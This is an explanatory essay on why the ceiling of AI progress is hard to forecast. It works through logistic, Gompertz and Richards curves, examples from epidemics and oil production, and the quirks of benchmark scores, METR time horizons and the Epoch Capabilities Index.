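# Forecasting AI progress when the remaining headroom is unknown

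## Growth curves, ceilings and headroom

Most forecasts of how capable AI will become, and how soon, start by plotting measured ability against time and extending the line. AI ability has risen fast for years, so the extended line climbs steeply. But every technology stops improving at some point, and growth that is about to flatten can look, until quite late, just like growth that will continue for decades. The record of AI up to late 2026 fits both continued growth and an approaching plateau, meaning a lasting period of little or no improvement. Which one happens depends on how much further AI can improve, which nobody knows.

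### Exponential and S-shaped growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its speed is usually given as a doubling time, the time it takes to double. With a doubling time $d$, a quantity that starts at $N_0$ reaches $N_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$ after time $t$. For example, under good conditions *Escherichia coli* can divide about twice an hour, so 1,000 cells become 2,000 in half an hour, 4,000 in an hour and about a million in five hours. With unlimited food and space, the colony would cover the surface of the Earth in less than two days.

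In a dish it does not get far, because the food runs out. The count starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off, and any growth path of that shape is an S-curve. The standard formula for one is the logistic curve:

$$N(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $K$ is the ceiling (the most cells the dish can support), $r$ sets the steepness and $t_0$ is the midpoint. The colony grows at a relative rate of $r(1 - N/K)$. While the count is a tiny fraction of $K$, growth is almost exactly exponential, with a doubling time of about $0.69/r$. Even at a tenth of the ceiling, the colony grows at 90% of its original rate. Absolute growth (new cells per minute) keeps rising until the inflection point, at half the ceiling, and then falls. At the inflection point, the count is only one doubling short of where unchecked exponential growth would have put it.

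Headroom is the improvement still available before the ceiling. It is easiest to measure in doublings, and a colony of $N$ cells with a ceiling of $K$ has $\log_2(K/N)$ doublings left. If the dish can hold a billion cells, a colony of a million has about ten doublings left, and a colony of 500 million has one. Ten doublings would take five hours at the early pace, but they take longer in practice because growth slows as the colony approaches the ceiling.

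Real S-curves need not be symmetric like the logistic curve. A Gompertz curve, another common formula, has a much more drawn-out approach to the ceiling than start. The ceiling can also move. For a population growing in a dish, the ceiling depends on the dish and the amount of food, and a bigger dish has a higher ceiling. The nearest counterpart in technology is a successor technology, a new method that takes over when an older one nears its ceiling, as jets took over from propellers.

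### How AI ability is tracked

The most familiar measure is the percentage score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. The score cannot go above 100, and once models score close to the maximum, the benchmark is no longer useful for comparing them. Researchers call this saturation.

The time horizon has no such built-in maximum. It is the length of task, measured in human expert working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known series of estimates. METR times human experts on each task, estimates how each AI model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the system works alone. AI systems are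 typically several times faster than a person on the tasks they complete.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch set the scale, which has no maximum, so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. When the index came out, a five-point gain went with roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so linear growth in the ECI corresponded to exponential growth in task length.

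All these measures have flaws. One that bears directly on headroom is that doublings of the time horizon are not all equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### What "AI is on an S-curve" can mean

People who say that AI is on an S-curve may be talking about one test, one method, AI ability as a whole, or adoption and revenue. Evidence that one of these follows an S-curve is often no evidence that the others do.

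The least controversial kind of ceiling is the maximum score on a single test. On October 23, 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models won more than nine in ten runs of the strategy video game Slay the Spire at its base difficulty. Six months earlier, the best models could hardly beat the game. The win rate now has to flatten because fewer than ten percentage points remain. Scores on any test with a maximum will also flatten if models keep improving. Epoch AI models the expected score on each benchmark as a logistic function of a model's ECI, and near the top of such a curve, a wide range of abilities yields almost the same score. Even if general ability rises at a steady pace, the score on each test will rise slowly, then quickly, and then level off.

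A ceiling can also apply to only one method. The usual candidate is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. For years developers improved their models largely by making pretraining runs bigger. If bigger runs stopped helping, ability could still rise by another route. A partial example began in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI tracks the best scores of the two groups separately. Among models without such reasoning, the best score rose from 126 points for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 138 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025, where the series ends, a gain of about 6 points a year. Reasoning models started at 137 and reached 162 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a gain of about 14 points a year. Anyone tracking only the older kind of model would have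 seen scores stop rising at 138, while the best model of any kind scored almost 25 points higher sixteen months later.

This shows that the end of one series implies little about the other. It does not prove that pretraining had reached its ceiling, because the older series was still climbing when it ended, developers had moved much of their effort to reasoning, and reasoning models begin with pretraining.

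If AI ability as a whole is near its ceiling, then no method now in use or soon to arrive will raise it much further. Only a measure that spans many tests and methods can provide evidence about that. Epoch AI reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two before. It dates the change to April 2024 and finds a similar but smaller acceleration in the time horizon that October. So a general plateau had not begun. These figures don't show how far away one might be, because a new method can speed up progress for a few years and then reach its own limits. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's first estimates for 2026, gives roughly this interpretation. It estimates that the time horizon is growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement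 learning (training by reward, the technique behind reasoning models) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

The spread of AI through the economy has its own ceiling, set by how many people and firms could use a product and what they will pay. This ceiling need not move with AI's abilities. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* of October 8 that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling faster than prices had for any other transformative technology. Falling prices could keep adoption and revenue rising for years after the best models stopped improving. Adoption and revenue could also level off while models kept improving, if most users found the tools they already had good enough.

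### AI in late 2026, and who needs the forecast

In November 2026, METR published updated time horizons from a suite with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles every 3.6 months (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI, about forty points above the GPT-4 of March 2023 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), and newer models have since taken the lead. Models are weaker at work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on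 Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Hong tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the group's standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

A doubling every 3.6 months is almost exactly tenfold a year, so the slowdown that some expected for 2026 or 2027 had not shown up in this measure by November. What that pace would lead to depends on the headroom. From a working week of 40 hours, a working year of 2,000 hours is between five and six doublings away, or about 20 months if the pace holds. With only two doublings left, AI would stop at tasks of about a month. With twelve, it would pass the length of a human career. (This is arithmetic on one measure of mostly technical tasks, and the judgment tasks could follow a different course altogether.)

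AI companies need forecasts of AI progress partly for their own safety rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its precautions, includes a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. The company meets it when capabilities advance twice as fast as in any sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and automation of that research is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, since progress there over the year to October 2026 was about twice as fast as the year before. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, a company that had expected progress to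 plateau in 2026 would have had no reason to prepare for such a threshold so early.

Governments take years to change laws, power lines and school curricula, so officials have to act on some view of what AI will be able to do when the changes take effect. If they expect a plateau but AI keeps improving, safeguards will arrive after the systems they were meant for. If they expect growth but progress levels off, the public may have paid for power plants that serve half-empty data centres, and students may have turned away from occupations that AI never took over. Investors and employers face similar risks.

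Forecasts erred in both directions in 2026. In January Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The longest on record was then about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 by year-end, so the forecast already allowed for some acceleration. By early March METR had measured about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) called the prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The measurement was rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. But in November METR's new suite showed a time horizon of a working week, close to the 40 hours that Cotra had given as an 80th percentile, meaning a one-in-five chance of a higher result.

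The opposite error appears in data on everyday work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons at 80% reliability that forecasters had extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's tasks. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap exists because the tasks differ, since METR itself describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work. A gap in level also doesn't by itself show that growth is slowing, though Naam argues that growth was slower too, at least inside OpenAI between June and October. Either way, an employer who had cut staff because of the longer horizons would have given AI systems work that they failed at far more often than planned.

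## Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

Forecasters cannot reliably find the ceiling by fitting a logistic curve to the first years of growth, because the ceiling has almost no effect on early measurements and many processes are not exactly logistic. The logistic formula has only three parameters, one of which is the ceiling, so any three measurements would be enough to calculate it if the process were exactly logistic and the measurements were perfect.

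### How faint the early signal is

Let $y$ be the quantity measured, $y_0$ its starting value and $K$ its ceiling. Logistic growth obeys

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = r\,y\left(1 - \frac{y}{K}\right)$$

The factor in brackets is the damping term, which falls from almost 1 to 0 as $y$ approaches $K$. If we divide both sides by $y(1 - y/K)$ and integrate, we get

$$\ln\frac{y}{K - y} = rt + \text{constant}$$

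so the ratio of the growth already used up to the growth still available rises exponentially from start to finish. Solving for $y$ gives

$$y = \frac{E}{1 + (E - y_0)/K}, \qquad E = y_0e^{rt}$$

where $E$ is the level that unchecked exponential growth would have reached by the same time. The fraction by which the real curve falls short of it is

$$\frac{E - y}{E} = \frac{y}{K}\left(1 - \frac{y_0}{E}\right) \approx \frac{y}{K}$$

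Once a quantity following a logistic curve has grown to several times its starting value, the percentage by which it falls below exponential growth roughly equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 2% of the ceiling, the curve is about 2% below the exponential.

Suppose two quantities start at 1 and double at the same initial pace, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 10,000.

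| Initial doubling times elapsed | Pure exponential | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.88 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.48 | 7.99 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 24.4 | 31.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 | 63.6 |
| 7 | 128 | 56.4 | 126.4 |

After three doubling times, the readings differ by about 6%, although the ceilings differ by a factor of a hundred. If each measurement has an error of 10%, that difference is too small to detect. After six doubling times, the readings are 39.3 and 63.6, which are easy to tell apart, but by then the lower curve has reached almost 40% of its ceiling and is less than one doubling time from its inflection point.

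Even the 6% figure overstates how easy the ceiling is to detect, because it assumes that the forecaster knows the true growth rate. Forecasters usually have to estimate that rate from the same data, and a slightly lower rate can produce nearly the same early readings as a low ceiling. For example, a pure exponential that multiplies by 1.955 in each period instead of 2 also reaches 7.48 after three periods, and until then it stays within 1.6% of the logistic curve with ceiling 100. A forecaster with only these readings would have to detect differences of one or two percent to tell a ceiling of 100 from no ceiling.

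The same fraction also determines how precisely a forecaster can estimate the ceiling from a reading. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* gives the derivative of the logistic curve with respect to $K$. In percentage terms, a 1% change in the ceiling changes the reading by 1% times the shortfall. On the curve with ceiling 100, the shortfall after three doubling times is 6.5%, so a ceiling of 110 instead of 100 would raise the reading by only about 0.6%. To estimate the ceiling to within 10% from that reading, a forecaster would need a measurement accurate to better than 1% and exact knowledge of the starting value and growth rate.

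More early readings help because independent errors average out, but they mostly improve the estimate of the growth rate. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis by Daly and colleagues of how much each part of a sigmoid, or S-shaped growth curve, depends on each parameter. Early readings depend strongly on the growth rate and hardly at all on the ceiling, while the reverse is true after the inflection point.

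### What an unknown ceiling does to the date

Putting $y = K/2$ into the solution gives the date of the inflection point:

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{K}{y_0} - 1\right) \approx d\,\log_2\frac{K}{y_0}$$

where $d = \ln 2/r$ is the initial doubling time. Since the date depends on the logarithm of the ceiling, doubling the ceiling delays the inflection point by about one doubling time. In the example above, it comes after 6.6 doubling times if the ceiling is 100 and after 13.3 if the ceiling is 10,000.

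A forecaster who knows the ceiling only to within a factor of a thousand is therefore unsure of the date by about ten doubling times. That is a century for something that doubles every ten years, but three years at the 3.6-month doubling time that METR found for the time horizon in November 2026.

The warning time is also short. On a logistic curve, if growth becomes visibly slower than exponential at a tenth of the ceiling, the inflection point is a little over three initial doubling times away.

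### How far along the curve a fit has to be

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) measured how uncertain the fitted parameters are when the process really is logistic. They made about 35,000 fits to simulated data, varying the size of the measurement errors and the share of the curve that the data covered, and tabulated the likely error on each parameter. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is precise to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling will be off by less than 20%, with 90% confidence.

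In *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, Modis (2024) applied the tables to energy data through 2018. For US oil pumped by conventional methods, the data covered 85% of the fitted curve, and the error on the ceiling was ±2.8% with 95% confidence. For world energy consumption, the data covered 70% of the curve, and the error was ±14% with 90% confidence. For US shale oil, the data covered only 30%, and the error was ±30% with 95% confidence.

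These errors are fairly small, but they don't contradict the worked example, because the tables assume that growth is logistic and will stay so. Total American oil production followed its fitted curve closely until about 2008, when the curve was 80% complete, and then rose sharply because of shale oil. The ±2.8% applies only to conventional oil, after Modis had separated out the shale oil that broke the pattern.

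Using the tables also requires knowing what share of the curve the data cover. That share depends on the unknown ceiling, so the forecaster has to estimate it from the fit. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, warns that every fitting program is biased toward a low ceiling, and recommends making several fits with different weights on the data points and keeping the one with the highest ceiling (within reason). Even with that correction, Modis's forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. Modis attributes this to bad luck, since the error was within the range that the tables allow.

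Sandberg and colleagues found the same bias in simulations. They estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy readings, the last taken when the curve had reached 27% of its true ceiling of 1. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.14. When they supplied the true growth rate, the average improved to 1.04, but the standard deviation rose to 0.19. The test was also easy, because their method assumed from the start that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, and a forecaster with no data would have guessed the midpoint, which was the correct answer.

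In another of their simulations, of a contagion spreading from person to person, the fitted inflection point fell at about the date of the forecast, whenever that was, until the real inflection point arrived. On a logistic curve, an inflection point in the present means a ceiling at twice the present level, and Sandberg and colleagues report that early estimates tend towards that value. A logistic fit to early data therefore tends to show about one doubling of headroom, however much there really is. It also tends to show that the data cover half the curve, which is the share required by Debecker and Modis's rule of thumb.

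Peak oil forecasts are a long-running example. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Later forecasts, many of them based on similar fits, kept putting the world peak in the near future while production continued to rise. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, but they note that the estimate can be too high if damping is strong at first and then eases.

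Fits can greatly overestimate the ceiling. In *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting*, Tátrai and Várallyay (2020) refitted outbreaks that had already levelled off, using only the first ten days of data, then eleven, and so on. When the fitted final total was far more than three times the current count, it was typically 5 to 30 times too high. After the earliest period of wild overestimates, a fitted total less than twice the current count was usually close to the truth. Judging reliability by this ratio still relies on the fitted ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the paper's forecasts of final totals for outbreaks still under way proved much too low.

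### Damping that early data do not contain

So far this section has assumed that the process is logistic and that noise is what makes the ceiling hard to estimate. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* that noise is the lesser problem. A forecaster with enough independent measurements could average it out, but no amount of early data can reveal the form of the damping term.

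The argument starts from a more general equation:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = r\,y\,H(y)$$

$H$ can be any function that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. In the logistic curve, $H$ falls in a straight line, $1 - y/K$. This would be correct for an epidemic if everybody had the same number of friends, chosen at random from the whole population, and met them equally often. Then, once half the population had caught the disease, half of the friends an infected person met would already have had it, and each infected person would pass it on at half the original rate. Real people have overlapping circles of friends and change their behaviour when others fall ill, so the true $H$ has some other shape. Armstrong drew curves with several different damping terms, all with the same starting level and growth rate. The curves nearly coincided at first, but their turning points and ceilings were far apart.

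The ceiling is hardest to infer when damping is absent until late. Sandberg and colleagues use the function $H(y) = \min(1,\ 2 - 2y/K)$, which equals 1 until the quantity $y$ reaches half its ceiling $K$. Up to that point growth is purely exponential, whatever the ceiling is. With this damping term, the two curves in the worked example would be identical up to a level of 50, so no number of perfect measurements taken before then could distinguish a ceiling of 100 from one of 10,000.

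Early data can easily fail to reveal the ceiling when whatever will stop growth has not yet begun to act. When a new product spreads, for example, the first buyers are enthusiasts, and the ceiling depends on whether the much larger group of cautious buyers follows. If the two groups behave differently, sales to enthusiasts provide no information about cautious buyers. In an example from Sandberg and colleagues, an infection spreads through two groups, which make up 10% and 90% of the population. Two quite different sets of immunity levels and incubation periods produced the same case numbers for 18 days, after which the case numbers diverged strongly.

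Modis answers that the logistic curve describes a law of growth under competition. Anything that multiplies and competes for a limited resource fills its niche along a logistic path unless a truly unprecedented event intervenes. If that is right, the form of $H$ is known and the only remaining uncertainty comes from noise. But the condition is hard to check in advance, as an example from Modis's own field shows. From 1977 Cesare Marchetti fitted logistic curves to the shares of wood, coal, oil and gas in the world's energy supply, and they described more than a century of data. Departures from the curves began in the mid-1960s, and for years supporters of the method expected them to disappear. They grew instead, and Modis now calls the original description "unquestionably no longer valid".

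### A bend that is not a ceiling

If early data are uninformative, even waiting until growth visibly slows may not be enough to reveal the ceiling, as the COVID-19 epidemic in Spain shows. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, opens its abstract with "No, they can't" in answer to whether anyone can forecast the turning point of an epidemic while it is still spreading.

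One epidemic model adds lockdown to the standard model, in which people are susceptible, infected, or recovered or dead. Each day a fraction $q$ of susceptible people goes into confinement and a fraction $p$ of those confined comes out. In the long run, a share $p/(p + q)$ of the susceptible stays exposed. Let $R_0$ be the number of people each infected person would infect without a lockdown. If $R_0\,p/(p + q)$ is below 1, the lockdown stops the epidemic. If it is above 1, the growth in infections first slows and then settles into a new, slower exponential, which continues until too few people are left to infect.

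The curve of infections bends downwards in both cases. With the middle values of their estimates for Spain, the doubling time lengthens from under two days to about a month, but the lockdown never brings infections to a peak. An observer who saw growth slow that much would very probably conclude it was about to stop.

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to March 29, 2020, two weeks into the national lockdown, and it matched those data well. Only 26% of the parameter values compatible with the data led to a peak, and the two ends of the 95% range gave nearly opposite forecasts, one flattening and the other still growing exponentially. The real peak came around April 18. The 26% may still have been a reasonable estimate, because the government closed all non-essential businesses on March 30, which the earlier data could not reflect. Even after the peak, the model's predicted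 end date for the epidemic was uncertain by about three months.

The range of possible futures remained very wide even when the team generated noise-free data from the model itself and fitted only the growing phase, so poor data were not the cause. Parameter differences too small to matter for the fit had effects that compounded as growth continued. Adding days of data did not always narrow the range.

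Castro and colleagues also note that logistic and Gompertz curves cannot represent growth that slows without stopping. Both curves have a built-in ceiling, so fitting one to a slowing trend will produce a ceiling even if none exists. This is a particular risk in technology, where growth may drop from a fast exponential to a slower one and continue at that pace for decades.

### How asymmetric curves move the estimate

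Among curves that do level off, the choice of formula can matter more than the data. In the Gompertz model the relative growth rate decays steadily with time. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* writes it as

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = r\,y\,e^{-bt}$$

where $b$ is the speed of the decay. Adding up all the growth from start to finish gives a ceiling of $K = y_0e^{r/b}$. Because $b$ sits inside an exponent, small errors in it become large errors in the ceiling. From a start of 1, a ratio $r/b$ of 4.6 gives a ceiling of 100. If the decay is 10% slower, the ceiling is 167, and if it is half as fast, the ceiling is 10,000.

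The logistic curve with ceiling 100 in the table above is at 1 at the start, 7.48 after three doubling times and 39.3 after six. A Gompertz curve with a ceiling of about 95,000 passes exactly through the same three points. At the whole doubling times in between, the two curves are never more than about 4% apart, so with 10% measurement error either would count as an excellent fit. At the last reading, when the logistic curve is almost at its inflection point, one forecaster could use these numbers to report between one and two doublings of headroom, and another could use them to report more than eleven. The curves separate soon afterwards. Two doubling times later, the logistic curve is at 72 and the Gompertz curve has just passed 100.

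A forecaster could try to avoid choosing a curve by estimating its shape from the data. The Richards curve allows this by changing the damping term to $1 - (y/K)^\alpha$. *A closer look at parameter identifiability* (2023) uses a modified form of it to model tumours. With $\alpha = 1$ it is the logistic curve. As $\alpha$ approaches 0 it becomes the Gompertz curve, and as $\alpha$ grows very large it becomes an exponential that stops abruptly at the ceiling. At $\alpha = 2$, the proportional growth rate of a quantity that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is only 1% lower than at the start, against 10% on a logistic curve. The extra parameter lets the model reflect uncertainty about the shape, but it must be estimated from the same early data, which widens the range of possible ceilings.

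Even an inflection point that has certainly passed does not determine the ceiling. It lies at half the ceiling on a logistic curve and at about 37% of the ceiling on a Gompertz curve, so an inflection point at a level of 50 implies a ceiling of 100 on the first assumption and 136 on the second. Sandberg and colleagues drew curves that match exactly up to the inflection point but level off at different heights because the damping changes afterwards. The range of possible ceilings is far smaller than before the inflection point, but the forecaster still has to know something about the curve's shape.

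### When the ceiling is known from outside

Armstrong points out that a forecaster can sometimes find the ceiling without estimating it from the growth data, by asking what would bring the damping term down to zero. For example, a disease cannot infect more people than there are, sales of a product that each household buys once cannot exceed the number of households, and a mine cannot yield more ore than it contains.

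With $K$ fixed this way, a logistic fit only has to estimate the starting level and the growth rate, and early data are enough to estimate both well. The outside estimate of the ceiling can be rough, because by the doubling rule an error of a factor of two shifts the inflection point by only one doubling time. Suppose that growth starts at 1, the ceiling is known to be about 10,000, and the doubling time is known to within 5%. The inflection point is then 13.3 doubling times from the start, give or take about 0.7 for the error in the doubling time and one more if the ceiling is off by a factor of two. A fit to the first three doublings alone would locate it much less precisely.

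But a known limit helps only if it is the one that stops growth. In Spain, the size of the population was a certain ceiling on total infections, but it was no use for forecasting because new infections began to fall when only a small share of people had caught the disease. Epidemiologists have a better estimate for an unchecked outbreak, which stops growing once a share $1 - 1/R_0$ of the population has been infected. That share is half if each case infects two others and two thirds if it infects three. The formula assumes random mixing, though, and $R_0$ is uncertain early in an epidemic of a new disease, when the forecast would be most useful. Oil forecasters also knew that the amount of oil in the ground was finite. A physical limit like this puts an upper bound on headroom, but something else may stop growth long before it is reached.

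Even with a known ceiling, the date of the inflection point depends on the shape of the curve. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 10,000 reaches its inflection point after 13.3 doubling times, but a Gompertz curve with the same ceiling, start and initial growth rate takes 29.5. Early data can help distinguish the two, because after three doubling times the Gompertz curve's growth rate would have dropped by a fifth, while the logistic curve's would have barely changed. Armstrong advises extending the pure exponential until it reaches the known ceiling, then estimating how much later the inflection point will come. For a logistic curve the delay is practically zero, since the exponential reaches the ceiling just as the actual curve passes half of it.

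A benchmark's maximum score is a known ceiling, but nobody has established an equivalent limit for AI ability as a whole.

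## What the measuring scale adds and hides

Even a known ceiling on a single benchmark can mislead a forecaster, because scores flatten near it however much ability grows. Other scales also change the apparent shape of progress. Fairly steady gains in test scores appear as exponential growth on METR's time horizon, but as a nearly straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### Scores that cannot pass 100

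Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, is a recent example. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best score on the full set was 8%. In March 2026 no model had reached 40%, according to the essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially*. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, using tools, in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2". The best score therefore rose by at most 32 points in the first fourteen months and by at least 34 in the next eight. At the faster pace it would pass 100%, the maximum possible score, by the middle of 2027, so the rise has to slow soon.

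Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, have already started to level off. They climbed from about 12% to about 94%, and an exponential curve fitted to them overshot each of the eight most recent models. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* is right that no exponential can describe a percentage for long. But the essay also treats the S-shape of the scores as evidence against exponential improvement in AI itself. That does not follow, because scores capped at 100% would level off whether or not AI was improving exponentially.

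One way to remove the bend that a percentage scale puts in a progress curve is to use the odds of a correct answer instead. Going from 12% to 22% roughly doubles the odds, and so does going from 94% to 97%. If odds are the better guide to ability, those three points near the top of a test represent as much improvement as the ten near the bottom.

Faulty questions lower the maximum score a model can reach by answering correctly. Suppose the answer key to a 100-question test is wrong on eight questions. A model that knew every answer would score about 92. A model at 88 would then have about four points left to gain, not twelve, and a forecaster who fits a curve with a ceiling of 100 will overestimate the remaining progress. A score of 97 would be a bad sign, because the model would have had to match at least five of the key's wrong answers, perhaps after seeing the key in training.

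### From test results to hours

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) to express AI ability in a unit people already understand. The version of the measure METR used in early 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with an automatic scorer.

METR first times skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, typically collecting about four attempts per task. It takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts as the task's length, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For the 29% of tasks with too few valid successes, METR uses a length supplied by an expert.

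Next, METR runs an AI model about six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $\alpha$ reflects how strong the model is, and $\beta$ is the drop in log odds each time the task length doubles. (This logistic curve describes one model's results across tasks. It has nothing to do with whether progress over the years is logistic.) At a 50% chance the left side is zero, which gives the horizon:

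$$h_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$$

At 80% the left side is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of $2^{1.39/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.7$ that factor is about four.

At a model's 50% horizon, its success rate can vary widely from task to task. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

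A model's horizon estimate can depend on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite took between one and four hours, the range in which the best models' horizons lay for most of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all of the few tasks lasting two to four hours, which lowered the fitted curve.

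The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individuals would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is expected if an error multiplies all task lengths by the same number, because that shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length could change the slope, but this was not tested. Such an error could arise if, for example, METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals.

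### Why steady scores become exponential hours

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) plotted the share of METR's tasks that each model solved, without converting it to hours. The share rose in roughly a straight line up to 2024 and in a steeper straight line after that. Each gain of about six percentage points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon.

The six points follow from how the suite is built. Its tasks range from about a second to about 30 hours, a span of just under 17 doublings. If the tasks are spread fairly evenly over that span, each doubling contains about 6% of them. A model that solves another 6% of the tasks therefore doubles its horizon, and a model series that gains six points at regular intervals increases its horizon exponentially. According to a comment under *How to game the METR plot*, o3 scored 66%, GPT-5 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. The nine-point gain from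 o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to a roughly threefold increase in horizon, measured in hours.

That could suggest that the exponential is an artefact of the formula, but a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity in the same discussion, replied that quite different curves fitted to each model's results still give an exponential trend. The employee attributed the trend to three facts about the data: task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, raw scores rise at a steady rate, and models fairly consistently do worse on longer tasks. The reply seems right, but the people who built the suite chose how to spread the task lengths. If they had included equally many tasks in every hour of length, instead of in every doubling, the raw score would have risen exponentially, so its straight line is no more the true shape of progress than the exponential is.

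Lewis suspects that the exponential growth in time horizons has more to do with people than with AI. The time a person needs rises steeply as a task gets harder for them. Someone who knows the multiplication table can answer a question from it in a second, but might need weeks with a textbook to solve a problem from a doctoral exam. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, a model that improves at a constant rate will show exponential growth in hours. Lewis also points out that if hours measured ability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Claude Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would count as more progress than all earlier AI development combined. On the raw score, by the six-point rule, the gain was about eight points.

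Hours may still be the right unit for an employer deciding how long a job to hand over. But a forecaster who sees a slowdown or an acceleration on one scale can't assume it holds on another. Suppose the time horizon followed a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours. At 500 hours, the inflection point, it would be gaining more hours per month than ever before, but the number of doublings per year would have fallen to half its early value. A complete halt, however, would show as zero growth on every scale.

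### Equal multiples are not equal steps

Counting headroom in doublings assumes that one doubling is about as hard as the next. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems. In METR's formula, difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of task length. The researchers replaced the line with a spline, a flexible curve that they constrained never to fall, and fitted it to the results from all the systems.

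The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Within that band, a task's length is a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI system. A small gain in ability can therefore carry a system across most of the band, so a rise in its horizon from 4 minutes to 15 may reflect little improvement. Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on groups of tasks left out of the fitting, and the predictions beat the straight-line version on all twelve of their measures. For some systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals.

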